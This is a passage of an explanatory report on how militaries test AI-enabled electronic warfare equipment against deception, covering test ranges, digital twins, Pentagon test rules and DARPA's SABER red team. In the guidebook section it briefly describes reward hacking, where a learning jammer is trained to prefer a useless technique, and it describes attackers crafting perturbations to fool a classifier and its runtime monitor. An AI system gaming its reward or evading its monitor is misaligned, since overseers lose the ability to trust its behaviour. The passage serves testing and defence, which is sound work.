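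The lack of reported deceptions also isn't evidence that successful ones were kept secret. Few learned identifiers may have been in service, and enemies had cheaper methods that worked, such as putting a radar reflector in a foam drone or using a cable instead of a radio.

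## Testing electronic warfare equipment on ranges and in laboratories

War has produced little public evidence about emitter identifiers being deceived, so a military must stage the deception itself to learn how its own equipment would cope. It needs an emitter that behaves like the enemy's and a record of how the equipment responds, preferably without the enemy listening in. These needs conflict, so testers use several kinds of test.

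### From recordings to exercises

EW testers usually start with cheap tests that they can repeat exactly and move on to expensive ones that are closer to combat. They first play recorded signals into the software. Then they connect the real receiver by cable to signal generators, an arrangement called hardware in the loop. An anechoic chamber, a room whose walls absorb radio waves, can hold a whole aircraft. On an open-air range the aircraft flies past real transmitters, and in a large exercise it does so alongside many other units.

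| Test | What it reproduces | What it leaves out | What an enemy could overhear |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recorded signals | Real signals with their noise and distortion | Any reaction by the emitter | Nothing |
| Hardware in the loop | The receiver's electronics, and an emitter that can react | Usually the antenna and the air | Almost nothing |
| Anechoic chamber | The whole aircraft with its antennas | Distance, movement and terrain | Very little, if the chamber is shielded |
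| Open-air range | Flight, terrain and reflections | Most of the enemy's emitters | Any transmission within line of sight |
| Large exercise | Many crews and units at once | Control and exact repetition | Transmissions, and how the units work together |

The simplest test uses recordings of real signals. Zurn and Arndt (2023), in *Using Digital Twins to Tame the Testing of AI/ML Systems*, point out that these recordings often lack labels, and that testers can't always work out which friendly, enemy or commercial emitter sent each signal. Without that information, testers can't score an identifier.

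Jeremy Twaits of NI, a test equipment maker, suggested in Mobility Engineering in 2022 that testers choose the kind of test based on which part of the system it stresses. Testing direction finding requires the real sensor because the result depends on it, while a simulation may be enough to test decisions. The same reasoning applies to deception. A simulation can test an identifier against an unfamiliar pulse interval, because the receiver hardly changes the interval. An adversarial perturbation may not survive the receiver's filters, so a convincing test needs the real filters.

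### Why a fixed script is not enough

Testers traditionally write a set of scenarios, simulate the threats in each and check the system's response against the known right answer. This suits a system that looks signals up in a table. A table that gives the right answer at both ends of a radar's frequency range will also give it in between, so a few tests cover the whole range.

A neural network can pass two tests and still fail on a signal that lies between them, because its response may not be smooth. Zurn and Arndt list "non-smooth or fractal response" among the reasons why AI systems are unpredictable. Testing every combination of signal parameters is impractical. Five parameters with 20 settings each give 3.2 million combinations, and at ten seconds per test, a single emitter would take about a year.

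Twaits compares testing electronic warfare equipment to finding out whether a child is good at chess. There are around 10<sup>45</sup> positions, too many to ask for the best move in each, and many have several good moves. It makes more sense to have the child play opponents of a suitable standard. The comparison suits jammers because several responses to a radar may work equally well. Identification is easier to score because the tester knows which emitter was transmitting. But the tester still needs an opponent that reacts, because a recording of an unjammed radar does not show how the radar would respond to jamming.

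A system that learns during missions is also difficult to test, because once it retrains itself, its earlier test results apply to a model that no longer exists. Haigh therefore argues that testers must validate the learning process instead of the finished model. They could, for example, give copies of the same system different sequences of signals, then measure how quickly each copy learns a new emitter, whether it still recognises the old ones, and whether it is less confident when it is wrong.

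Haigh lists twelve learning goals for testers to evaluate, including the amount of data needed, the speed of learning and the ability to cope with surprise. The list does not include resistance to signals that an enemy has chosen to mislead the system. The closest item is robustness to variation in the data, which is different. In the attack that gradually moved a satellite system's stored fingerprints towards the attacker's radio, each step was small enough to pass for ordinary variation. Testers could include such sequences only if they anticipated them.

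### Opponents that react

A closed-loop threat simulator responds to what the equipment under test does. Suppose a jammer sends a radar false echoes that gradually move away from the aircraft. An open-loop simulator keeps transmitting the same pulses whether or not the echoes would deceive a real radar. A closed-loop simulator receives the false echoes, calculates how they would affect the real radar's tracking and behaves accordingly, perhaps by losing the aircraft and starting a new search.

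The best public source on this work in the United States is the *FY 2025 Annual Report* of the Director, Operational Test and Evaluation (DOT&E), published in March 2026. DOT&E is the Pentagon office that oversees the testing of weapons under realistic conditions. The report's chapter on threat simulation, *Test and Evaluation Threat Resource Activity (TETRA)*, describes a joint effort with the Defense Intelligence Agency. In the 2025 fiscal year, TETRA completed more than 50 high-fidelity closed-loop threat models and helped deliver 21 new emulator systems to test sites.

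A closed-loop model of an ordinary radar reacts by following that radar's fixed rules and does not learn. TETRA is also developing "cognitive, AI-driven" threat models for testing cognitive EW, but DOT&E does not say how many of the completed models learn, if any do. The organisation also examined 38 projects on AI-enabled EW, wrote 19 reports on subjects such as test methods and rapid reprogramming, and collected the results in a compendium for testers and intelligence agencies. This work suggests the Pentagon is still working out how to test cognitive systems.

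An enemy radar that learns is difficult to model even with good intelligence about it, because its behaviour depends on its history. Testers would need to run the simulated radar through many possible histories.

Simulators are also of limited use for testing specific emitter identification (SEI). A simulator can copy an enemy radar's frequency and pulse interval, but it transmits through its own amplifier and so has its own RF fingerprint. A test with simulators can therefore show whether an identifier recognises a type of radar, but not whether it can tell the enemy's individual radars apart. An identifier trained on range data might even learn to recognise the range's simulators. Real enemy equipment avoids this problem, and TETRA helps to obtain it, but usually in small numbers.

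Twaits warns that pulse descriptor words may not capture everything a cognitive threat can do, and recommends working with I and Q samples. A simulator driven only by descriptor words can't transmit a computed perturbation, because the perturbation lies in details that those words omit.

### A digital twin joined to real hardware

DOT&E's *2024 Annual Report* concluded that dedicated operational tests alone could not adequately cover the complexity of AI models. Zurn and Arndt, both of the Georgia Tech Research Institute, propose a digital twin, a software copy of a system that its users keep in step with the real one, to help fill the gap. The proposal grew out of a working group that the institute ran for DOT&E in 2020 and 2021, and DOT&E's chief scientist is a co-author.

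One example is a hypothetical cognitive EW receiver that uses learned models for four tasks: recognising waveforms, sorting pulses by RF fingerprint, identifying threats by class instead of by table entry, and choosing which frequencies to listen to. All four models need retraining as threats change, and each retraining requires another round of tests.

The twin alone would not be realistic enough, because the analogue parts at the front of a receiver add noise and distortion that are hard to model. Zurn and Arndt therefore combine it with a real receiver in a laboratory. Both can take signals from recordings, real signal generators or a digital simulation, and software adds the effects of movement, terrain and reflections. An AI model in the simulation also generates waveforms outside the range that enemy radars are known to use, which exposes the receiver to unfamiliar signals.

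Training and testing then go through these steps:

1. A scenario generator simulates a flight past enemy and civilian emitters and labels every signal.
2. Engineers record what reaches one learned component, such as the waveform recogniser, and train that component separately on the twin.
3. They repeat the test with the real hardware.
4. They put the component back into the complete system and test it there, first on the twin and then on the hardware.
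5. Once they have done this for every component, starting with those earliest in the processing chain, they test the whole system again.

The twin's advantage is that it can run faster than the hardware, which has to run in real time. Testing 10,000 hours of signals would take more than a year on the hardware, but about four days on a twin running a hundred times faster. Engineers can then check a smaller number of cases on the hardware. To find out whether the twin is accurate, they would record signals at the real receiver during chamber and range tests, feed them to the twin and compare its outputs with the receiver's.

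This is a sensible division of labour, but Zurn and Arndt describe an architecture and do not report results from a working one. To keep the twin simple, they feed digital samples in after the analogue front end and suggest imitating its effects in software. Leaving out the real front end matters for deception because its effects help determine whether a perturbation survives. A twin that got them slightly wrong could make a receiver look safer or more vulnerable than it is, so tests of perturbations should rely mostly on the hardware.

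Zurn and Arndt also call for adversarial testing, but none of their steps includes an attacker trying to fool the trained receiver. The AI model that generates waveforms produces unfamiliar signals, but it does not search for ones that the receiver gets wrong. Such a search should be fairly easy to add, because the twin gives testers direct access to each component. Like other white-box attacks, it would represent a worst case.

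The approach would be harder to apply to a jammer, because a jammer changes what the enemy does next. The receiver in the example mostly listens, so the simulated enemy can largely ignore it. When DOT&E surveyed the programmes it oversaw in 2022, about 7% had built a digital twin of any kind or planned to, and none had used one for operational testing.

### The state of American testing in 2026

In *Test and Evaluation Resources*, DOT&E calls for more emitters, and more types of them, so that ranges can reproduce the crowded spectrum of a modern war. It also wants open-air threat simulators that testers can reprogram rapidly, and mobile equipment to record every signal transmitted during a test. Without those recordings, testers may not be able to establish which of many overlapping signals a receiver misidentified.

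Simulation can't yet make up for the missing emitters. DOT&E reports that the most capable adversaries are developing weapons faster than the United States can build validated, high-fidelity models of them. For operational tests, recent shipboard EW programmes had only two threat models that the intelligence agencies had validated. This doesn't contradict TETRA's 50 new models, because ships need models of anti-ship missiles and of the radars on the platforms that launch them.

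Two models are very few, however many times the testers run them. Suppose an identifier handles all $n$ of the threat types in a test, and that these are a random sample of the enemy's types. The largest share $q$ of all types that it could still fail on, at the usual 95% confidence level, follows from

$$(1-q)^n = 0.05$$

$q$ is 78% for two types and 6% for 50. Even these figures are optimistic, because an enemy would favor radars that the identifier gets wrong rather than choose at random.

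Several aircraft programmes ran into similar limits. According to DOT&E's *EA-37B Compass Call Rehost*, a new jamming aircraft had 25 weeks of ground and chamber tests and 40 weeks of flight tests, mostly against less advanced threats. DOT&E attributes this to a Pentagon-wide shortage of suitable simulations, laboratories and ranges, and considers the tests adequate "at a baseline level". The Navy's Next Generation Jammer did at least as well as its predecessor against the threats available. The ranges lacked the newest enemy systems and a complex enough environment, so DOT&E supplemented the flight results with the programme's simulation data.

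Planned tests do not always take place. The Navy has been buying an improved EW receiver for its ships at full rate since 2016. DOT&E's *Surface Electronic Warfare Improvement Program (SEWIP) Block 2*, from the previous year's report, attributes a three-year delay in the receiver's follow-on tests to a lack of ships and test resources. The Navy then planned a test on a destroyer in fiscal year 2025, but bad weather and problems with the ship prevented it.

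Defense Daily's *RTX Completes Flight Testing Of AI-Powered Radar Warning Receiver As Customers Line* reports that Raytheon completed flight tests of its ALR-69R warning receiver with machine learning that identifies and prioritises threats. Completing these tests establishes that the equipment runs on an aircraft, but not how it would respond to a radar designed to fool it.

Testing also requires people who understand such models. DOT&E says that measuring the performance and risks of AI-enabled systems requires expertise in software integration and data analysis, and that the teams who attack systems during cyber tests need to know more about machine learning. Yet the Pentagon has recently cut its testing workforce, and DOT&E plans to study which skills are now missing. DOT&E's *F-35 Lightning II* reports that testers carried out three of the nine cyber tests planned for the fighter in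 the 2025 fiscal year, mainly because so many members of the team had left. Cyber testing is a different specialty, but a staff shortage would affect deception tests in the same way.

### EPAWSS: effective, as far as anyone could test

The Eagle Passive Active Warning Survivability System (EPAWSS) is the new EW suite of the American F-15E and F-15EX fighters. It warns the crew of enemy radars, identifies and locates them, and can respond with jamming or decoys. It works from a mission data file, and public documents do not describe it as a learned identifier. The case shows how well the Air Force could test an advanced EW suite even without the difficulty that learning adds.

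DOT&E's *F-15 Eagle Passive Active Warning Survivability System (EPAWSS)* describes several kinds of test that the Air Force used on the system. In July 2023, a laboratory in California tested its jamming against two closed-loop threat simulators. That December, a laboratory in Ohio tested its radar warning function against a realistic background of signals. Between August 2023 and January 2024, F-15s flew with EPAWSS over ranges in Florida and Nevada, where other American fighters acted as enemy aircraft.

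DOT&E concluded that EPAWSS was effective in the conditions the ranges could produce, but that its performance in modern combat was unknown. The flights provided usable data on how well it located emitters, but not enough to judge its jamming, partly because the simulated threats were not realistic enough. The Air Force also had not flown the same missions without EPAWSS, so the tests could not show how much it improved the fighters' chances of survival.

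The limited jamming results also differed between the ground and the air, though DOT&E still judged the jamming "potentially effective". Perturbations are more delicate than conventional jamming, so their laboratory and flight results may well differ too, which makes it risky to test deception entirely indoors. The programming software for assembling threat data was also hard to use and too slow for the Air Force's updated requirements, and the squadron responsible for it reported 20 deficiencies.

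The Air Force nevertheless approved full-rate production in early 2025 and awarded Boeing a $615.8 million contract, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *F-15 EW Suite Declared ‘Effective,’ But Full Extent of Capabilities in Combat*. The decision was defensible, because waiting for perfect ranges would have left crews with much older equipment.

DOT&E had recommended a fuller evaluation of the jamming against modern threat simulators during later tests of the F-15EX. Those tests have started, but DOT&E's *F-15EX Eagle II* reports in March 2026 that they have not yet produced any data on effectiveness. Testers tried to collect some during a large exercise, but DOT&E and the Air Force's own test centre both decided that the exercise was not operationally representative, and they could not use the results. Even a large exercise can be a poor test if its organisers designed it for another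 purpose, such as training.

The magazine gives secrecy as a second reason for the limited testing, saying that the Air Force doesn't want to reveal in the open air what EPAWSS can do. There is less evidence for this reason. DOT&E's public account of EPAWSS mentions only the shortcomings of the ranges and the missing comparison. The Air Force has reportedly said, in general terms, that it moved some tests and exercises into simulation because adversaries could watch them outdoors. This very likely applies to a new jammer too, but it is unclear how much it limited these tests.

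### What a realistic test gives away

Radio signals do not stop at the edge of a range. The distance in kilometres at which two antennas have a line of sight to each other is roughly

$$d \approx 4.12\left(\sqrt{h_1}+\sqrt{h_2}\right)$$

where $h_1$ and $h_2$ are their heights in metres. A jammer flying at 10,000 metres is therefore in view of a ship with a 25-metre mast about 430 kilometres away. Satellites can listen from overhead.

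An outdoor test of deception can expose the deceptive signals, because an emitter has to transmit them and anyone listening can record them. If the testers have found a waveform that fools their own identifier, it might also fool the enemy's, and transmitting it openly would waste it, just as using a wartime reserve mode in peacetime would. A warning receiver doesn't create this risk by itself, since it only listens and its output stays on board.

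The test reveals more to a listener if the identifier controls a jammer. The listener then hears both the deceptive signal and the jammer's response, and can work out which signals the identifier got wrong. With enough of these pairs, an enemy could train a substitute model and compute perturbations against it. A learning radar needs many trials, which it may never get in a war, but a thorough series of outdoor tests could also supply them in advance. Making a test more realistic and complete therefore makes it more useful to the enemy as well as to the tester.

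Moving the test indoors protects the secrets but makes the result depend on the simulation. Engineers check a simulation by comparing it with real flights, and if the deceptive signals are never transmitted in flight, they can check it only with ordinary ones. A simulation could reproduce ordinary radar pulses accurately and still misrepresent the small distortions that a perturbation depends on. Access to simulations is also limited. DOT&E's *F-22A* reports that the Air Force needs a simulated version of that fighter's new sensors to test them adequately but has not funded one.

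Testers could ease the conflict by splitting the test between an outdoor range and a shielded laboratory. On the range, they could transmit a harmless stand-in, such as a perturbation with the same power and bandwidth but computed for an unrelated model, and measure how the air and the receiver distort it. In the laboratory, they could then apply the same distortions to the secret signal. This would give a fair idea of whether the signal survives transmission and reception, but not of how a crew in flight reacts to a wrong label. Testers would also have to repeat the process for receivers with different electronics.

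## Test rules for military AI and red teams that attack it

Deception tests need ranges and laboratories, but they also need rules on when testing is required, who plays the enemy and what the results must cover. For AI in American weapons, the main rulebook is the Department of Defense's *Operational Test and Evaluation and Live Fire Test and Evaluation* (2024), or Manual 5000.101. It took effect on December 9, 2024, and covers the AI-enabled and autonomous systems that the Pentagon buys, including highly classified ones. Operational tests measure how well a system works when military units use it in realistic conditions. Live fire tests measure how well it withstands enemy attack and, for a weapon, how much damage it does.

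### Four datasets, one of them withheld

The manual divides the data for a learned model into four sets:

| Dataset | Source | Purpose | Shared with developers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training | Real or synthetic data | Fitting the model | Yes |
| Validation | Same population as the training data | Checking progress and adjusting the training settings | Yes |
| Test | Possibly the same population again | Measuring the finished model | Yes |
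| Independent test | Separate examples based on military scenarios | Judging performance in operations | No |

The independent test set shares no examples with the other three. It has to cover familiar and new conditions, allow for spurious or erroneous inputs, and grow more comprehensive over time. The testers withhold this set from developers because developers who can see a test tend to fit their model to it, even without meaning to.

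Ensuring that the training and independent sets share no examples is a weak safeguard for emitter identification. One recording session with one radar yields thousands of pulses. If half go into each set, the sets have no pulse in common, but all the pulses were recorded with the same receiver, over the same path through the air and at the same temperature. The Wi-Fi networks that Al-Shawabka and colleagues trained would have passed such a test almost perfectly and then done no better than guessing the next day. To prevent this, testers would have to separate the sets by day, place and receiver. The manual's requirement for new conditions supports such a separation, but it leaves the details to each programme.

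A stored dataset also can't represent an enemy who computes perturbations for the model in service. Perturbations saved from last year's model may have little effect on this year's, even if this year's is just as vulnerable. Testers therefore need the model itself. The manual tells them to work with the programme manager on contracts that give access to the model's architecture, trained parameters and training data, which is everything a white-box attack requires.

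Without such a contract, testers may be unable to inspect the model inside the equipment. They could still use a substitute model to design attacks, but these are usually less effective, so the equipment might look safer than it is.

### Which attacks the manual requires

The manual's measures of a model's performance include accuracy and robustness against adversarial inputs. Tests of the model by itself "may include" an evaluation under attack, but live fire testing of the whole system must include data poisoning, interrogation, evasion and extraction.

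Two of these have clear counterparts in electronic warfare. Poisoning corrupts the training data, and evasion deceives the trained model through mimicry or an adversarial perturbation.

The glossary defines the other two terms, interrogation and extraction, more vaguely. Interrogation is querying an AI system to obtain information, which would fit a radar that tries different waveforms to find out which ones draw jamming. Extraction is using AI to retrieve information from data. Security researchers normally use that word for stealing a model or its training data, and that is probably the intended meaning in the manual, but a programme could meet the written definition without attacking anything.

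The manual also doesn't specify how much power or knowledge the attacker should have, or how many errors are acceptable. This is understandable in a document that covers everything from trucks to jammers. But as a result, a programme could comply by testing against one weak perturbation, and two programmes could both report robustness after very different tests.

Three of the test methods it mentions would each find different faults in an emitter identifier:

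- **Combinatorial testing** covers interactions between settings. For five signal parameters with 20 settings each, about 400 well-chosen tests can include every possible pair of settings. At ten seconds each, they take a little over an hour, compared with about a year for all the combinations. It can miss faults that need three particular settings at once.
- **Differential testing** compares similar systems and treats disagreement as a sign of a fault. Testers could run a learned identifier alongside a threat library and investigate every signal that the two label differently.
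- **Fuzz testing** feeds a system random and unexpected inputs. It is good at finding software that crashes, but it is a poor way to find adversarial perturbations, because random changes rarely have the same effect.

Engineers often compress a model to fit it into smaller equipment aboard an aircraft. Another provision in the manual calls for testers to consider the effects of this compression, which can change how the model responds to small differences in a signal. A robustness result for the original model may therefore not hold for the compressed one.

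### Systems that learn from rewards

The manual focuses on supervised learning, in which a model learns from labelled examples, because test procedures for it are the most mature. It does not apply to reinforcement learning, generative AI or "other advanced types of AI", but the Pentagon intends to update it when test procedures for those mature.

The AI-specific test procedures therefore cover only some cognitive EW systems. They apply to a model that learned to name radars from labelled recordings, but not to a jammer that learns from rewards which technique works best, although the jammer must still go through ordinary operational testing. If both are in the same pod, testers have AI-specific procedures for the part that identifies the radar but not for the part that chooses the response.

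The test rules do not ban learning during a mission as such. If a supervised identifier retrains a small final stage in flight, as Haigh suggested, the manual appears to apply. Test plans must then state when and how often the model trains, including during the test, and what retesting this requires. The programme manager must also have a strategy to stop operational data from harming the model. This requirement is right for equipment that learns from signals an enemy may have chosen, but the manual does not explain how to meet it.

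The exclusion also applies only to the system under test, so it does not prevent testers from testing a supervised identifier against an emitter that learns from rewards. The manual gives "cognitive electronic attack" as an example of what its tests cover but does not explain it further.

The Pentagon had apparently not revised the manual by the summer of 2026. In July, *DoW Manuals & Publications*, an official list from the Department of War (the Defense Department's new name), still gave the manual's original date and recorded no changes. Other test rules have changed. The department's *Cyber Developmental Test and Evaluation* (2026), for instance, took effect in February. Two months earlier, *Weapon Systems Testing* (2025), from the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, had called for updated test policies.

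The office responsible for the manual, DOT&E, has meanwhile shrunk. According to GAO's *Weapon Systems Testing* (2026), a reorganisation cut its authorised civilian posts from 89 in May 2025 to 30 in June, and the number had risen back to 45 by January 2026. The list of programmes it oversees fell from 265 to 173 in fiscal year 2025, for several reasons. A programme that leaves the list must still follow the manual, but DOT&E no longer has to approve its exceptions. With half its former posts, DOT&E is unlikely to write procedures for the hardest kinds of AI quickly.

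### Searching for the worst case

Government teams also test equipment while contractors are still developing it, when faults are cheaper to fix. The Department of Defense's *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Systems Guidebook* (2025) advises them on this testing. Unlike the manual, it is not binding, but it explains more fully why tests should include attacks.

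Its main recommendation is to measure average and worst-case performance separately. A learned model can fail on a signal that lies between two it gets right, so conventional test designs tend to make such models look more predictable than they are.

The guidebook recommends using red teams and automated searches to find the worst cases, with each test result determining the next test. Suppose a small shift in pulse width lowers the model's score for the correct radar. The search would shift the pulse width further in the same direction, add a shift in frequency and keep whichever combination lowers the score most. An enemy with access to a copy of the equipment could run the same search.

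A search for failures does not measure how often a model fails in ordinary use. If the search finds 30 failures in 1,000 attempts, the failure rate in ordinary use could be far lower than 3%. But a model that fails on only one signal in a million may be useless against an enemy who knows which signal that is.

Automated search also requires a simulation that the military has accredited for the purpose, and suitable threat models are scarce. Mathematical proof is an alternative in principle, and the guidebook mentions a tool that verified safety properties of a network with 10,000 neurons. But the input alone to the fingerprinting network that White and colleagues trained is 16,384 numbers per pulse, so proofs about such a network would be much harder.

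The guidebook also describes runtime assurance, a way to limit the damage when a model is unreliable. A simpler and more dependable system runs alongside the learned one, and a monitor selects which to use at each moment. In an EW receiver, the simpler system could be the threat library. The monitor might switch to it when a signal is unlike anything in the training data, or when tiny changes to the signal would alter the model's answer.

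The second criterion is better suited to perturbations, which leave a signal looking almost normal. But an informed attacker could look for a perturbation that makes the wrong answer stable, so the monitor raises no alarm. Testers would therefore have to attack the model and the monitor together.

Contracts can also discourage robustness. In the guidebook's example, a chemical detector whose makers are paid for catching every attack raises too many false alarms to be usable. Similarly, if a contractor building an emitter classifier is paid only for accuracy on ordinary signals, it has little reason to use adversarial training, which usually lowers that accuracy somewhat.

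The guidebook says a little more about reinforcement learning than the manual does. It lists electronic warfare as one use of reinforcement learning and warns of reward hacking, in which a model earns a high score without doing its job. If a jammer earned a reward whenever a radar stopped transmitting, an enemy could teach it to prefer a useless technique by switching the radar off for a few seconds each time the jammer tried it. The guidebook leaves a fuller treatment of reinforcement learning to a later edition.

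### SABER: a red team for AI in the field

In *Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness (SABER)*, presented in March 2025, three months after the manual took effect, Bastian (2025) told potential bidders that "operational AI red-teaming does not exist". Nathaniel Bastian, an Army officer, manages SABER, a DARPA programme to build an AI red team, a group that plays the enemy and attacks AI-enabled systems to find their weaknesses. His slides stated that the Pentagon had no guidelines for certifying such teams, no suitable test ground, no adequate tools and no established procedures.

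DARPA had a reason to describe these gaps starkly, because it was presenting a programme meant to fill them. But the test office evidently saw a need too, since SIGNAL Media's *DOD Agency Propelling the Evolution of AI Red Teaming* lists it among SABER's partners, along with US Cyber Command and the National Security Agency.

The programme's premise is that nobody has practically demonstrated adversarial attacks on AI in operational settings. According to DARPA's *SABER* page, researchers have mostly tested them in simulations or in physical settings far more controlled than a battlefield, so the risks to military systems remain largely unknown. The experiments on emitter identification fit this description, since nearly all the tests with real transmitters took place indoors over a few metres.

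Before SABER, DARPA ran Guaranteeing AI Robustness Against Deception (GARD), which concentrated on defences and on shared tools for evaluating them, mostly with images. A 2023 National Academies review of AI testing for the US Air Force also discussed deliberate attacks. SABER focuses on carrying out attacks, and DARPA's *Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness (SABER) Frequently Asked Questions (FAQ)* (2025) states that DARPA is not interested in developing defences under the programme, although the red team will share what it learns with the owners of the systems.

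The red team combines physical, AI, cyber and EW methods. Bastian identifies eight places to attack, ranging from the surroundings where a system collects its training data to its sensors, data links, databases and finished model. Bastian told SIGNAL Media that earlier work had focused too much on the model. For a learned identifier, the places to attack would include the computer where analysts label recordings. An enemy who broke into it might find changing a few labels easier than delivering a perturbation over the air.

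An attack is in scope if it affects the AI. The red team may use radio interference to corrupt the data that a perception model receives, because the model then makes a mistake. Jamming a drone's control link is out of scope because it is a conventional EW effect. A perturbation transmitted to a learned identifier would qualify under this rule, since it uses a radio signal to make a model err. But SABER does not include emitter identification, because neither of the systems that DARPA chose does it.

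### A ground vehicle and a drone

DARPA planned SABER as a two-year programme with two nine-month exercises. In the first, the red team tries to slow down an autonomous ground vehicle that finds its way across rough terrain using cameras, thermal imaging, satellite navigation, lidar (which measures distance with laser light) and radar. In the second, the red team tries to make the reconnaissance or strike missions of a small rotary-wing drone fail. The drone carries cameras and possibly a thermal sensor.

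Each exercise includes four experiments, at the end of months one, three, six and nine, and each lasts at least a week. The red team learns from one experiment and improves its attacks for the next. It also works with different amounts of information. DARPA lists white-box, grey-box, black-box and "hidden-box" access, and the last presumably gives the attacker even less information than black-box access. A human supervises the vehicles, and the results account for that person's decisions.

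Very little of what the red team learns about fooling a camera will apply directly to a radar warning receiver. A printed pattern that makes a vehicle detect an obstacle, for example, has no obvious equivalent in a pulse train. The experimental design would transfer much better. An air force could test an identifier on a range using the same varying levels of access, repeated experiments and supervised operation.

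### Scoring the attackers

Bastian defines the red team's effectiveness as

$$R = \frac{1}{\theta_P P + \theta_T T + \theta_C C}, \qquad P = \frac{N}{B}$$

where $B$ is the system's performance without an attack and $N$ its performance under attack, so $P$ is the share of performance that remains. $T$ and $C$ are the time and cost of producing the attack, scaled to a common range, and the weights $\theta$ add up to one. A higher $R$ means a more effective red team. DARPA wants $R$ to rise by 10%, 20% and 40% above the first experiment's result in the three that follow.

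Suppose, with made-up numbers, that the weights are 0.6 for performance and 0.2 each for time and cost, and that the vehicle averages 20 kilometres per hour when nobody attacks it:

| Attack | Speed under attack | $P$ | $T$ | $C$ | Weighted sum | $R$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First experiment | 16 km/h | 0.8 | 0.70 | 0.50 | 0.72 | 1.39 |
| More harmful | 12 km/h | 0.6 | 0.70 | 0.50 | 0.60 | 1.67 |
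| Faster and cheaper | 16 km/h | 0.8 | 0.35 | 0.25 | 0.60 | 1.67 |

Both later attacks raise $R$ by 20%, but only one slows the vehicle further. The other does the same harm as before in half the time and at half the cost, which helps an attacker because an enemy can repeat a cheap attack. A commander who saw only $R$ would not know whether the vehicle had become easier to stop.

The formula also needs to be used carefully. A chart in the slides defines $B$ as the drone's mission success rate and $N$ as its failure rate. Suppose an attack cuts successes from 80% to 40%. Under the general definition, $P$ is 40/80, or 0.5. Under the chart's definition, $P$ is 60/80, or 0.75, up from 0.25 without the attack, so $R$ would fall as the red team improved. The general definition must be the intended one. The slides also call $1/R$ a proxy for the security risk, although $1/R$ falls when attacks become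 more harmful, faster or cheaper.

For an emitter identifier, $B$ could be the share of threats it recognises without deception, and $N$ the share it recognises under deception. Neither measure would count the false alerts that decoys cause, so testers would also need to report the share of alerts that are true.

### No public results yet

No results from either exercise appear to be public. Kitware (2026), a software company, announced in May that it had won a two-year, $4 million contract under SABER to develop physical attacks and take part in field tests, so at least some of the work is probably unfinished. Outsiders may learn little even after the exercises end, because the programme is classified Secret and researchers need DARPA's approval to publish.

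American forces might also meet such attacks outside SABER. Holland & Knight's *Department of War's Artificial Intelligence-First Agenda* (2026), a law firm's summary of the Pentagon's AI strategy, describes Swarm Forge, a project that pairs elite units with technology companies to find new ways of fighting with and against AI. Such experiments could reveal weaknesses that nobody had thought to test for, but they can't replace controlled tests, because units looking for tactics that work have little reason to repeat failed ones.

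These rules and programmes are American and do not determine how other countries test their equipment. Defence researchers elsewhere know about the problem. Britain's Defence Science and Technology Laboratory has supported work on identifying radars, and researchers at China's National University of Defense Technology have attacked a model that identifies aircraft transponders. But neither country's papers show what its armed forces, or NATO, require of an identifier before it enters service.

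### What an adequate deception test would report

Under the American manual, testers largely decide what a deception test includes. The experiments on emitters suggest what testers would have to report for a commander to rely on the result.

A test report should first state what the attackers knew and had access to. SABER's levels of access are a good start, but labels like "black-box" have left out a lot in published studies. The report should therefore give specifics, such as whether the attackers knew the model's type and the receiver's signal processing, and whether they had recordings of the same emitters. It should also state whether they knew about any defence and had time to adapt to it. A white-box result shows how badly the system could fail if an enemy captured the equipment, while a result with little access is closer to what would happen in the first weeks of a war.

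Testers should vary the attacker's power and report how errors increase with the perturbation-to-signal ratio, because a result at one power level reveals little. They should also state where in the receiver they measured that ratio. Repeating the test with random noise of the same power would separate the effect of deception from that of ordinary interference. Testers should also measure how much the disguise degrades the emitter's performance, because an identifier that a radar can fool only by giving up half its range is still useful.

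For at least part of the test, testers need to transmit real signals into the actual receiver, preferably into several receivers of the same model. Test ranges limit what they can transmit in the open, but a test through a cable or in a shielded chamber would still include the receiver's own filters and distortion.

Testers also have to be honest about how much data they have. A radar sends a thousand pulses a second, so a short flight yields an enormous number of them, but pulses from the same encounter tend to succeed or fail together. If there are $n$ pulses in total and $m$ in each encounter, and the results within an encounter have a correlation of $\rho$, they carry about as much information as

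$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1+(m-1)\rho}$$

independent pulses. Ten encounters with 1,000 pulses each and a correlation of 0.5 are worth only about 20. If the identifier was right 90% of the time, the margin of error is roughly 13 percentage points, not the 0.6 that 10,000 independent pulses would give. More encounters would help far more than longer ones.

The test should include emitters the model has never seen, in realistic proportions, and testers should report how often the model labels them "unknown" and how often it does the same to familiar ones. The test should also include a crew, because the harm depends on what people do with a wrong label. The manual already requires testers to evaluate whether users can recognise and react to unexpected behaviour. This matters because crews can learn to trust a system's labels, as Patriot's crews had by 2003.

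A made-up example shows how these measures work together. Suppose a crew always responds properly to a correct label, 90% of the time when the answer is "unknown", and 10% of the time when the label is wrong:

| Condition | Correct | "Unknown" | Wrong | Proper response by crew |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No deception | 95% | 3% | 2% | 98% |
| Random noise | 94% | 4% | 2% | 98% |
| Perturbation, little access | 85% | 8% | 7% | 93% |
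| Perturbation, white-box | 40% | 15% | 45% | 58% |
| Mimicry | 30% | 50% | 20% | 77% |

The white-box perturbation does more harm than mimicry, even though mimicry lowers accuracy the most of any attack here. The model often labels the mimic "unknown", which puts the crew on guard. If a report gave only accuracy, defenders would focus on mimicry instead of the more harmful attack.

Finally, each result applies to one version of the model. After an update, testers have to compute new attacks for the new version and run both versions on the same signals to find out whether an improvement on one emitter has created a weakness elsewhere. An urgent update may not leave time for this. A test with 50 emitters, four kinds of deception and 40 trials of each combination has 8,000 trials. At ten seconds each, they take 22 hours on one test bench, nearly all of the 24 hours that the US Air Force allows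 for its most urgent changes.

Several test benches could share the work, or testers could check the most dangerous emitters first and test the rest after the update's release. If they then found a serious weakness, crews could go back to the previous version, an option the manual asks testers to support. That version would lack the change that made the update urgent, so commanders would have to decide which weakness the enemy was more likely to exploit.
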